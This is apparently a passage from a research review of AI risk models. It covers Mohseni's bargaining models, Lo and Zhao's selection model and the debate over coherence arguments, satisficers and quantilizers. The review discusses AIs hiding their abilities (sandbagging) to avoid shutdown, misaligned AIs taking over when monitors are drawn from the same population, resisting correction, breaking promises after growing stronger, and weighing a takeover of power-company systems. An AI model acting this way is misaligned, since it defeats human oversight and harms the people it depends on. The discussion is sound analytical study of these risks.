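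Competition also affects how much people receive for their help. If several AIs compete to work with people, people's share rises, but never above 1 − θ. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, the AI can deal with whichever group asks for least, so each group ends up with no more than it would get without a deal.

This could divide people. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. At θ = 0.5, the other 95% would already need the AI to care a good deal about them to stay better off. This result depends on Mohseni's assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose. If the majority had as much bargaining power as the elite and as little to lose, it would not need the AI's care at θ = 0.5 either.

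People can also bargain by threatening damage. Once the AI is fully independent, a threat preserves people's old standard of living only if they could destroy a larger fraction of the AI's potential output than the share of resources they need, which is 25% in the example. This becomes harder as the AI grows. An attack that would destroy half its output today would destroy only 5% if it became ten times as productive. An AI that gave people resources only because of their threats would also have a reason to disarm them, since it would be better off without the threats.

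### Promises that a stronger AI would not keep

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies a theory that treats war as a failure of bargaining, in which two sides don't reach an agreement that would benefit both. He expects people and AI to misjudge each other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. He also expects them to have trouble making credible promises, because an AI's power can increase suddenly.

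In Mohseni's model, a change in power can undermine a promise. Suppose κ is 100 today and θ is 0.5. Under the bargain in the table, people get 26% of the resources, and the AI produces 74. An upgrade would raise κ to 1,000 and θ to 0.8. The same bargaining rule would then give people only 14%, and their welfare would fall from 0.65 to 0.44. People who foresee this will stop the upgrade if they still can.

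Stopping the upgrade would leave both sides worse off. If the AI went ahead and gave people 27%, they would be slightly better off than today, and the AI would produce 730 instead of 74. The AI therefore has a reason to promise them 27%. But it faces a commitment problem, because after the upgrade it could produce 800 without people and would no longer have a reason to keep the promise, so people have no reason to believe it now.

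A threat to stop powerful AIs also gives them a reason to hide their abilities. Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to an AI, and tests would expose 60% of attempts at concealment. Concealment would then be worth 4 on average, so the AI would hide its abilities if the other disadvantages of doing so added up to less than 4. Mohseni finds that this applies to AIs whether or not they care about people, provided that people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable and that such AIs are not too common. An AI that underperforms on purpose may therefore be no more likely to be misaligned than other capable AIs.

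Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how far they improve, designing AI systems to be similar to humans, and letting them take part in democratic institutions. Better measurement would make misjudgments of strength less likely, but it would not make an AI's promises more credible. Limits on improvement would do more for credibility because they would slow the change in power. Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AIs to future terms while people can still stop the transition, since later terms would reflect the AI's greater power.

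Proposals for AI property and contract rights rely on courts to solve this problem. Mohseni objects that somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces it, people depend on that AI's goodwill. If developers build obedience to the law into the AI itself, they have solved a form of the alignment problem. The objection is strong against law as a permanent substitute for alignment, but it doesn't rule out using legal rights to keep the peace while the AI still needs people.

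### How much an independent AI would have to care

When θ reaches 1, people add nothing to the AI's output, and an AI that cares only about its own goal does worse if it leaves them anything. People then stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them or if they can still harm it enough. Mohseni represents care by α, the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI puts on people's welfare. The rest of the weight goes to the AI's own goal.

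If the AI has all the bargaining power and people can't threaten it, they are better off than before AI only if

α > κ / (κ + u′)

where u′ is how much people's welfare would rise per unit of extra resources when their share is x_h. In the example with s = 4, u′ is about 1.47. An AI with a capability of 10 must have an α above 0.87. At a capability of 100, α must be above 0.986, and at 1,000 it must be above 0.998. A more capable AI gives up more of its own output for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it has to care more about them to leave them the same share.

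The requirement rises towards 1, or perfect alignment, only if the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit compared with the value people would get from them. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible might have such goals. One that wants to prove ten particular theorems would soon have little use for more resources, so it could leave people enough without being almost perfectly aligned.

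People's needs could also shrink as the AI's abilities grow. If s rises from 4 to 400 while κ rises from 1 to 100, the required α stays at about 0.40. Mohseni doubts this could continue forever, because people need some land, food and energy no matter how good their technology is.

The exact values of α mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the AI's goal and people's welfare. The effect of insatiable goals is clearer. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters. People needed an α of at least 0.9 in 42% of them when the value of the AI's goal grew with the AI's capability, and in none when it did not. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose for the parameters and are not probabilities.

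Mohseni therefore accepts part of Barnett's argument. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, the end of their partnership does not leave people worse off than before. An AI with a limited goal also has little reason to harm people who want only material comfort. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI. Even an AI that wants few resources has reason to resist a correction that would interfere with its goal, and the more effective the correction, the more the AI must care about people to accept it.

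A moderate amount of care may even make the transition harder. In another of Mohseni's examples, people stopped upgrades that could have benefited both sides in 65% of cases when α was 0. The share rose to 86% when α was 0.8, because a caring AI gave people such good terms at the start that they had more to lose by letting it become independent. People no longer stopped such upgrades only once α passed about 0.995.

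### Selection among AIs that do not bargain

An AI might be unable to calculate its interests well enough to bargain like this. Lo and Zhao avoid the problem by modelling AI lineages as populations that natural selection shapes, whether or not any system understands that it depends on people. In their model, even a lineage that would die without people is worse off for helping them if people repair helpful and unhelpful systems equally often, because helping uses resources and brings no extra repairs.

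In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a fault strikes all of a lineage's systems at once with probability p. In normal times, helping people reduces a system's growth by a fraction c. After a fault, people restore helpful systems with probability a and other systems with probability 1 − a, so a measures how accurately they direct their help. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, and h is the ratio of this capacity to the capacity that people supply.

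If people do no more than repair systems after faults, selection favours lineages in which the fraction of helpful systems is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a + h) / (2a − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The formula applies when a is above one half. The term p/c represents the value of helping as insurance, which rises when faults are common and helping is cheap. The other term subtracts the protection that a lineage gets without helping, either because people restore unhelpful systems by mistake or because the lineage can restore itself.

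Suppose that faults occur in 2% of generations, helping people reduces growth by 10%, and a lineage cannot repair itself. With perfect accuracy, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of systems help people. At 95% accuracy, the figure falls to about 15%. Below about 86% accuracy, selection favours no helpfulness at all.

Self-repair has a similar effect. With perfect accuracy, helpfulness disappears once a lineage's own repair capacity reaches about 20% of what people supply, or about 13% at 95% accuracy. An AI lineage could therefore lose its incentive to help people long before it is self-sufficient.

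People can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times, for example with extra hardware or money. If they identify helpful systems with 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of normal growth offsets the 10% of growth that systems lose by helping, and selection then favours a fully helpful lineage. This resembles the repeated trade that Salib and Goldstein want the law to support, but it works even if the AIs don't understand why they benefit.

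Mohseni considers punishment instead of reward. In his model of selection, aligned AIs leave some resources to people, while misaligned AIs keep everything and so spread faster unless monitors catch enough of them. If monitors catch 80% of misaligned AIs and each one caught loses half its resources, misaligned AIs lose 40% on average. This stops them from spreading if aligned AIs leave people 25%, because misaligned AIs then lose more to punishment than aligned AIs give up by sharing. But if the monitors are themselves AIs drawn from the same population, misaligned AIs take over once they exceed 37.5% of it, because too few honest monitors remain.

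### How the incentive to help could disappear

The conditions that favour helpfulness may not last. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage can protect itself by helping people or by building its own repair capacity, and selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. When self-repair gives more, helpfulness drops abruptly to zero.

A growing AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, each system gets less of it as the number of systems grows. Self-repair then becomes relatively more important, and helping people becomes less valuable as insurance.

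People might also stop checking which systems are helpful. Checking takes effort, but even people who don't check may benefit from helpful AI. Lo and Zhao find that if people who check get no extra benefit, selection eventually eliminates them. This is the least convincing part of the model as a guide to the near future, because it treats checking as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations. A government or an insurance company could pay people to check. Still, any one customer or company may prefer to leave the checking to others.

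### When dependence prevents extinction

People may not survive if AI systems are only somewhat helpful. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity speeds up human population growth, while other AI activity slows or reverses it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common relative to people. In their simulations, when AI is very common, the human population keeps growing only if at least 32% of AI activity is helpful.

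In one simulation, only 20% of the AI systems' activity is helpful, but the AI lineage cannot restore itself. As the AI population grows, the human population begins to shrink. With fewer people to make repairs, each new fault destroys more of the AI population until it collapses. The human population then recovers, and the AI population grows again. The AI systems' dependence on people prevents human extinction here, even though these systems do people more harm than good when they are common.

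When the AI can partly restore itself, simulations with the same starting conditions may turn out very differently. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 of them, each with a different sequence of faults. Within ten human generations, helpfulness reached the level people needed in 52% of them. In one of these, five faults in the first human generation slowed the AI's growth. This gave the human population time to grow and supply more repairs, which made helping more valuable. In a simulation that went badly, only one fault occurred in the first generation, and the AI population grew so fast that the human population began to decline before helpfulness had risen far enough.

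The result that dependence prevents extinction offers limited reassurance, because the human population in the model can fall very low before it recovers, and a real population that small might die out from disease or famine. The model also assumes that harm affects population growth gradually, which gives a shortage of repairs time to weaken the AI, but a sudden attack that killed everyone would not.

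## Whether a capable agent must have coherent preferences

In Saklakov's model, the AI weighs attack against cooperation by valuing every possible future on one fixed scale. According to a popular argument, developers wouldn't need to build in such a scale, because any sufficiently capable agent would come to act as if it had one. Otherwise it would keep losing things it values for nothing in return.

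An agent's preferences are coherent if they satisfy certain axioms. An observer can then describe the agent's choices as maximising expected utility, whether or not the agent calculates it.

### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument has two premises.

1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes choose a dominated strategy.
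2. Sufficiently capable agents will not choose dominated strategies.

People who argue that sufficiently capable agents act as expected-utility maximisers usually go on to predict that such agents will gather resources and resist shutdown.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) traces the first premise to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected-utility theory from an agent's need to avoid vulnerabilities. Yudkowsky later defended the premise in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that all support it.

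### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It has four axioms and concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome.

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
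- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to one with the same chance of Y, provided both gambles otherwise lead to the same thing.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when Z is likely enough.

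If an agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), each outcome can be given a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. If its preferences violate any of the four, no such numbers exist.

The numbers describe how the agent trades one risk against another. The theorem-proving AI from the earlier example valued control of the world's computers at 100, human supervision at 60 and being switched off at 0. The 60 means the AI is indifferent between guaranteed supervision and a gamble with a 60% chance of control and a 40% chance of being switched off. Doubling all three numbers would not change any of its choices.

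This is a convenient way to summarise an agent's choices. Even with only three outcomes there are infinitely many lotteries, but three numbers are enough to work out which of any two lotteries the agent prefers. However, the theorem does not address losses or exploitation, show that any real agent satisfies the axioms, or specify what the agent values.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that in a world without chance, the axioms would require only a consistent ranking of outcomes. An AI there could predict exactly what each action would lead to, so the independence and continuity axioms would have almost nothing to apply to. Such an AI would presumably be at least as dangerous as one facing uncertainty, yet it is hard to believe that having a ranking implies wanting to take over the world.

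### Paying to go in circles

The usual way to connect the axioms with losses is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off overall. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with A and pays 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. It is then back where it started but 3 poorer, and it would accept the same trades again.

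The agent can lose money this way even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky describes someone with circular preferences about where to be, who wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Making the preferences consistent does not determine where the person should go. Similarly, three pizza toppings can be ranked in six ways, and any of these rankings prevents the agent from paying for a series of trades that ends with the topping it started with.

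In an exchange with Thornley, Shah states a small theorem based on this example. It concerns an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If no series of moves can take money from the agent and return it to where it began, then over any loop of moves it must demand at least as much in total as it would pay. For example, if it would pay 2 to move from the first world to the second and 3 to move from the second to the third, it must demand at least 5 to move back to the first.

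This result shows that an agent that avoids losses has no circular preferences, assuming that it has a price for every move and that its prices never change. It does not show that the agent satisfies the other axioms.

### Options an agent cannot compare

An agent might have no circular preferences but still be unable to rank some pairs of options. Thornley distinguishes this from indifference by asking what happens when one option improves slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which violates completeness. The person can still pick one arbitrarily if they have to, but that doesn't show they are indifferent.

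The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A⁻ the egg with a one-dollar fee. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but can't compare B with either of them. It starts with A, and its preferences allow it to swap A for B and then B for A⁻. If it makes both swaps, it has paid a dollar to end up with the egg it already had. This can happen even if it knew about both offers from the start.

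In the circular money pump, the agent prefers every swap. Here it merely has no preference against them, so it can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg (A) for the album (B), it refuses A⁻ and keeps the album. It has lost nothing by its own standards, because it does not consider the album worse than the egg.

Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A now or wait and choose between B and C, and it waits. If it prefers B to C, the rule could force it to take C only if B were worse than A. But then C would also be worse than A, so an agent that could foresee this would have taken A.

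The proof is less reassuring when an agent can't foresee its options. Suppose it gives up A for B, then loses B in a fire and must choose between A⁻ and something even worse. Read literally, the rule forbids both. A sensible agent would make an exception, but it might need many exceptions if surprises are common. Thornley replies that such a loss can come from ignorance or poor reasoning, so it need not reveal a defect in the agent's preferences.

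Preferential gaps could greatly affect whether an AI confronts humans. An AI might have no preference between being switched off today and running for another week, even if one option were made slightly better or worse. It therefore wouldn't prefer to make a small sacrifice to stay on. Its preferences would allow it to resist shutdown but give it no reason to, unlike those of Omohundro's chess robot. Money pumps alone don't show that a capable AI would have to lose this gap, though developers may not know how to train an AI to have one.

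### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah raised a different objection in 2018. Even if capable agents do act as expected-utility maximisers, we might not be able to infer anything from this about what they will do. Any agent, however it behaves, maximises a utility function that gives it 1 point for each action it would in fact take, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for any other action.

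Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Even if a random number generator controlled its motors, the robot would perfectly maximise a utility function that ranked its actual sequence of twitches above every alternative. AI Impacts likewise concludes, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

The construction needs one correction if the robot can stop working. Suppose its usual behaviour makes it break down after three actions, scoring 3 points. If it did something different on its second action, it could avoid the breakdown, behave as usual through its tenth action, and score 9 points. Its usual behaviour would then no longer be the best. To fix this, the robot gets no more points after it first departs from its usual behaviour.

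Under a utility function like this, even an agent that pays to go in circles can count as coherent, because it may value having made exactly that journey. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares it to a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. An airline that claimed to have pumped money out of the tourist would be wrong, because the tourist wanted to visit Paris and come back.

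Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces Shah's argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Together they imply that maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. Fernandez accepts the logic but thinks it misses an important connection between utility maximisation and goal-directedness. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also finds Shah broadly right but treats the matter as more complex, although its author later lost confidence in the two definitions it uses.

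The disagreement depends largely on what counts as an outcome. Paying 3 to get A back is a mistake for an agent that prefers more money and cares only about the final state of the world. But if an agent can care about whole histories, including its own actions, no sequence of choices has to be a mistake. Shah allows that a capable AI might care about future states of the world, but he thinks someone has to give a reason why it would, such as people's wish to build systems that achieve goals, because the theorem does not provide one.

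### Pressure on the agent's inner workings

Grace's first reply to Shah is that an argument can change how likely we should think a kind of behaviour is without ruling anything out. A twitching superintelligence may be logically possible, but that alone is not a reason to plan for one.

The second reply is that behaviour can look coherent from outside while the preferences producing it conflict. Grace imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay parked, but the second couple has a reason to settle the argument and drive off.

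Grace gives a more practical example in which an assistant bot buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The person now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and can't attend the morning classes. These choices could be consistent with a utility function over whole histories. But the bot may want its user to have a good membership and to save money, and weigh those aims differently in each decision. If so, it has reason to change how it decides.

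Pressure toward more coherent preferences can come from the agent, which may correct itself, from its makers, who may correct it or select a better one, or from more coherent competitors, to whom it may lose out. The makers may well have the strongest incentive. If incoherence wastes one dollar a week, fixing it saves a single user $52 a year, which might not justify $500 of engineering, but a company with a million users would save them $52 million a year.

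Grace expects agents to become coherent by changing their preferences as little as they need to. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is unlikely to start caring about some exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less effort working against itself and so achieve more. Grace therefore thinks pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and so at least weakly towards risk.

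This is a good answer to anyone who uses the twitching robot to argue that coherence can't matter. However, it assumes that preferences exist separately from behaviour, and Grace concedes that it isn't obvious what these would be inside a machine. One critic objected that if we can identify an AI's preferences only by watching what it does, Shah's problem returns. The answer is more convincing for an AI with distinct internal processes that researchers could examine, or one that noticed its own conflicting aims and tried to resolve them.

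Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans are a reason to doubt that it is overwhelming, since many still have inconsistent preferences after hundreds of thousands of years of human existence. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The independence axiom requires the same choice in both cases, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in each option.

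### Whether the theorems exist

Shah questions what follows from maximising expected utility, whereas Thornley denies that anyone has proved the argument's first premise. He examines the results that AI safety writers have called coherence theorems and finds that none of them shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated strategy.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
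|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Agents can count as expected-utility maximisers exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | Any link to losses |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results from other axioms, with Savage also deriving an agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any link to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that guarantee a loss | Any restriction on preferences |
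| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Any link to losses or preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

A Dutch book shows why the distinction between beliefs and preferences matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, so they would spend $1.20 and collect $1 whatever the weather. This guaranteed loss is a good reason to make one's beliefs consistent, but it doesn't show that one must be able to compare any two goods, such as eggs and wedding albums.

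The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offered money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. Thornley replies that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. He also argues that the rule about options already turned down defeats the argument for completeness. He adds that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas people forecasting AI behavior need to know what capable systems will do.

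Shah objected to the title of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* rather than to most of its mathematics. He argued that informal explanations of theorems never list every assumption. By a looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in some way. Shah's result about prices fits this definition, and Thornley agrees that it is a theorem. Another reader thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other possible money pumps.

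Shah and Thornley agree that an agent with complete and transitive preferences can avoid dominated policies only by maximising expected utility, but that no theorem shows that a capable AI will have complete preferences. Anyone who argues from coherence that a capable AI will maximise expected utility therefore needs another reason to expect complete preferences. One practical reason might be that developers will train AI systems to score every outcome, which would make complete preferences likely.

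### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that the second premise, that capable agents will avoid such losses, is false in its strict form. Developers, and perhaps AI systems that help with the research, will put a great deal of work into making AI systems competent, but they will remove a weakness only if doing so is worth the resources it takes.

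Successful organisations tolerate this kind of weakness. Suppose three members of a company board rank plans X, Y and Z from best to worst. Alice's ranking is Z, X, Y, Bob's is X, Y, Z, and Carol's is Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. In theory, someone could lead the board around this cycle repeatedly, charging it for each switch, yet many boards decide by majority vote in highly competitive markets. Either few people get the chance to exploit them, or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

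The same may be true of an AI. To exploit it, someone would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the right trades. Even if its preferences satisfied every axiom, a fraudster could still lie to it, and a better-informed investor could still beat it on the stock market. Bales suggests that developers might do better to improve the AI's knowledge of finance.

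Perfect coherence may also take more computing power than any agent has. If a situation has 30 relevant features, each either present or absent, it has over a billion possible states. An AI can group similar states to make the calculation manageable, but then it overlooks differences between them. Bales thinks expected-utility theory can still be useful, since an agent might use approximations that come close to maximising. Researchers have also developed theories of satisficing and other ways to decide without finding the best option.

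An AI with circular preferences might even have reason not to build a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it could make its successor consistent by having it prefer A to C instead. The successor would then give up resources to replace C with A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

Bales also argues that nobody has shown how to guarantee a loss for every agent that violates continuity. Suppose an AI would pay a penny to avoid a risk of disaster, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. This seems extravagant, but each payment does reduce the AI's risk. If the AI thinks the disaster is infinitely bad, it may consider every such payment worthwhile, although it would still have to ask whether the penny could reduce the risk more if spent elsewhere.

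He concludes that optimisation may push AI systems towards approximate coherence, especially in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. This seems the most defensible version of the premise. It gives good reason to expect an AI that trades every day to stop losing money in obvious ways, but much less reason to expect it to have a consistent view on whether to seize the world's power stations, a decision it may never have faced.

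### Whether goals settle down

An expected-utility maximiser has reason to protect its present goal, but this doesn't explain how an agent would come to have a fixed goal.

In forum debates, one side expects an AI's unstable goals to become stable as it improves itself. One participant illustrates this with Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice turns on a switch, werewolf Alice turns it off, and each wastes effort undoing the other's work. Human Alice might try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two might agree on a compromise and become a single agent that pursues it. On this view, an AI whose goals change from week to week has a similar reason to make its goals permanent.

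This explanation works best when an agent's goals conflict over the same thing and the agent can foresee the conflict. If Alice wanted to write letters as a human and run in the forest as a werewolf, her two selves could share a body for years without much trouble. The explanation also requires that Alice have a way to bind the werewolf, and an AI may not know how to fix its own goals without damaging its abilities.

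Others in the debate think learning systems have many values, each active only in some situations. When a person first has to choose between charities, everyday rules such as not stealing give little guidance. The person might adopt a new principle, such as doing the most good for the most people, and then restrict it where it conflicts with older commitments. An AI could likewise revise its values as it meets new problems. *Contra strong coherence* similarly contrasts an agent that maximises one simple utility function with an agent whose habits, learned through past rewards, respond to its situation. The two could behave alike on familiar tasks but very differently in extreme situations.

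An agent can also maximise expected utility while remaining open to correction, if it is uncertain what it should be maximising. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that fetching coffee is worth 1 to the people it serves, but sees a 5% chance that it has misunderstood them so badly that fetching coffee would be worth −1,000. The expected value is 0.95 − 50, or about −49, so it does better to ask first. It can keep revising its estimate of what people want without changing its aim of serving them. Coherence therefore doesn't by itself make an agent resist changes to everything it currently values, though this agent could still resist changes to its underlying aim.

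An AI whose goals keep changing would not necessarily be safe either. One participant points out that it could still seek most of the things that are useful for many goals, such as money and computing power. But it might be less willing to spend years preparing for an attack, because it might no longer want the results by the time they arrived.

### Students who trade for funny prices

A recent exchange about a classroom shows the limits of the pressure towards coherence. A teacher runs a pretend stock market, but the students don't care how much pretend money they have at the end. They want the displayed prices to match numbers they find funny, like 69 or 666. To get those prices, they will buy absurdly high and sell absurdly low, leaving easy profits for anyone who wants them. The person who proposed the example argues that coherence theorems fail in this classroom because the students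 don't care about the outcome the theorems would measure.

The reply is that such students quickly run out of money. If each starts with $1,000 and loses $50 every time they push a price to a funny number, they can do it only 20 times. Traders who buy low and sell high end up with the money and set the prices from then on. A market can therefore become more coherent even if none of its members wants it to.

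The reply is right about the market if some traders want profits and the game lasts long enough. If the lesson ends after ten trades, or the teacher keeps handing out more money, the students can keep enjoying themselves. They got what they wanted, so in that sense they were never incoherent. The market reduces the influence of people who want funny prices, but it doesn't make them want money instead.

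The same distinction applies to AI. Training can discard systems that waste resources, and competition can leave more resources with those that don't. Defenders of coherence arguments point out that companies already train AI systems on long tasks and reward them for the results. A system that went in circles would score badly, even if it had an elaborate preference for doing so. This is a reasonable argument for expecting capable AI systems to steer effectively towards results. But it depends on what companies choose to reward, and a system can learn to do its assigned tasks well without caring about anything after they are finished.

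Coherence also doesn't determine how far ahead an agent looks. In Saklakov's model, an impatient AI that leaves people alone is just as coherent as a patient one that confronts them, since both can have complete preferences, avoid every money pump and maximise expected utility. An AI that wants only to follow its instructions today can be as coherent as one that wants to control the world's computers in a thousand years. Pressure to stop wasting resources would make each better at getting what it wants, but would give the first no reason to adopt the second's ambitions.

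## Agents that fall short of maximising

Real agents often don't look for the option with the highest expected value. They may stop at the first acceptable plan, run out of time to think, ignore long-term consequences, want only a limited amount of anything, or refuse to use certain methods. Each departure affects both an AI's motive for seizing power and its motive for sparing what it depends on, often by different amounts.

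Suppose an AI that relies on people for electricity has a routine plan that is certain to yield a value of 80. It could instead try to take over a power company's control systems, which it believes has a 10% chance of working and yielding 1,000. If the takeover fails, the AI loses its electricity and gets nothing. The takeover has an expected value of 100, so a maximiser would attempt it. It would choose the routine plan if it put the takeover's chance of success below 8%.

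### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices do the calculations that maximising requires. He suggested that they set an "aspiration level" that separates satisfactory outcomes from unsatisfactory ones, and take the first satisfactory option they find. This is known as satisficing. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above $15,000 without waiting to see whether a later buyer would pay $25,000.

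An AI content with 70 stops at the routine plan if it considers that plan first. If it considers the disruptive plan first, its choice depends on whether every possible outcome has to reach 70 or only the expected value. Simon's rule applies to every outcome, so the AI rejects the disruptive plan, which may yield nothing. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) define a satisficer in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* as an agent that picks at random among the options whose expected value reaches a threshold. Both plans reach it, so this AI chooses the disruptive plan half the time.

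If the AI comes to want 90, only the disruptive plan satisfies the threshold rule. Simon thought aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, so a run of easy successes could raise the AI's target. Under Simon's own rule, neither plan would now be acceptable, and the AI would lower its aspirations or look for a third plan. He had seen people look for new options when he gave students and friends a problem whose outcome depended on an event of unknown probability. They avoided an option that promised "very large profit or ruin" and tried to invent safer ones. An AI's designers would have to build in or train a similar caution.

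Satisficing also weakens the motive for restraint. Suppose the AI's routine work gradually damages the local grid, which cuts the AI's yield from 80 to 72. A maximiser would give up to 8 to prevent this, but an AI content with 70 would do nothing until its yield fell below 70, when the damage might be hard to repair.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the earlier theorem about optimal agents to satisficers and several other kinds of agent. In their example, Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and anything above 3 is satisfactory. In four of the six possible orders, death and one of the fruits are both satisfactory, so a satisficer picks between them at random. In the other two, death is worth 0, so it always survives.

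On average, the satisficer survives two times in three. An agent that ignored the values and picked an outcome at random would survive just as often, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. The result comes from the number of outcomes, so Thorstad's objection to counting them applies. Still, it shows that lowering an agent's standards is not enough to remove the tendency that Turner and colleagues found in optimal agents.

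### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a design by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for agents that optimise only to a limited degree. It gives the example of a maximiser whose goal is to win money on the stock market and gives no weight to avoiding a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a range of actions that people might ordinarily take, ranks them by expected value, and picks at random from, say, the top tenth.

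A quantilizer of this kind chooses no action more than ten times as often as people would. If one in 10,000 ordinary plans is disruptive, each choice has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disruptive. Over 1,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one disruption could still reach 63%. The design also passes on some human restraint. People rarely wreck their own electricity supply, so a quantilizer that copies them will rarely do so, even if it doesn't know that it needs the electricity.

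Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers quantilizers, but only those that start with every available option equally likely. It doesn't cover quantilizers that start from ordinary human behaviour, which is what makes the design attractive. A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to train a quantilizer, according to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* moves further from maximising by proposing agents that don't use a utility function.

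### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational agent would always take the best action at once, but working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line of play would find the right move, perhaps 10^50 times too late. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore ask which program, rather than which action, is best. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better on average in the situations the machine will face:

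best program = the program l, among those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here E is the set of possible situations, each with a probability, and V is the average value of the results.

In one example, an agent can choose among three methods of reaching a decision, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. Used on its own, the 7-second method meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.21. The 5-second method meets it half the time, so its expected value is 0.25. The agent therefore does better with the 5-second method than with the 7-second one, although its decisions are worse.

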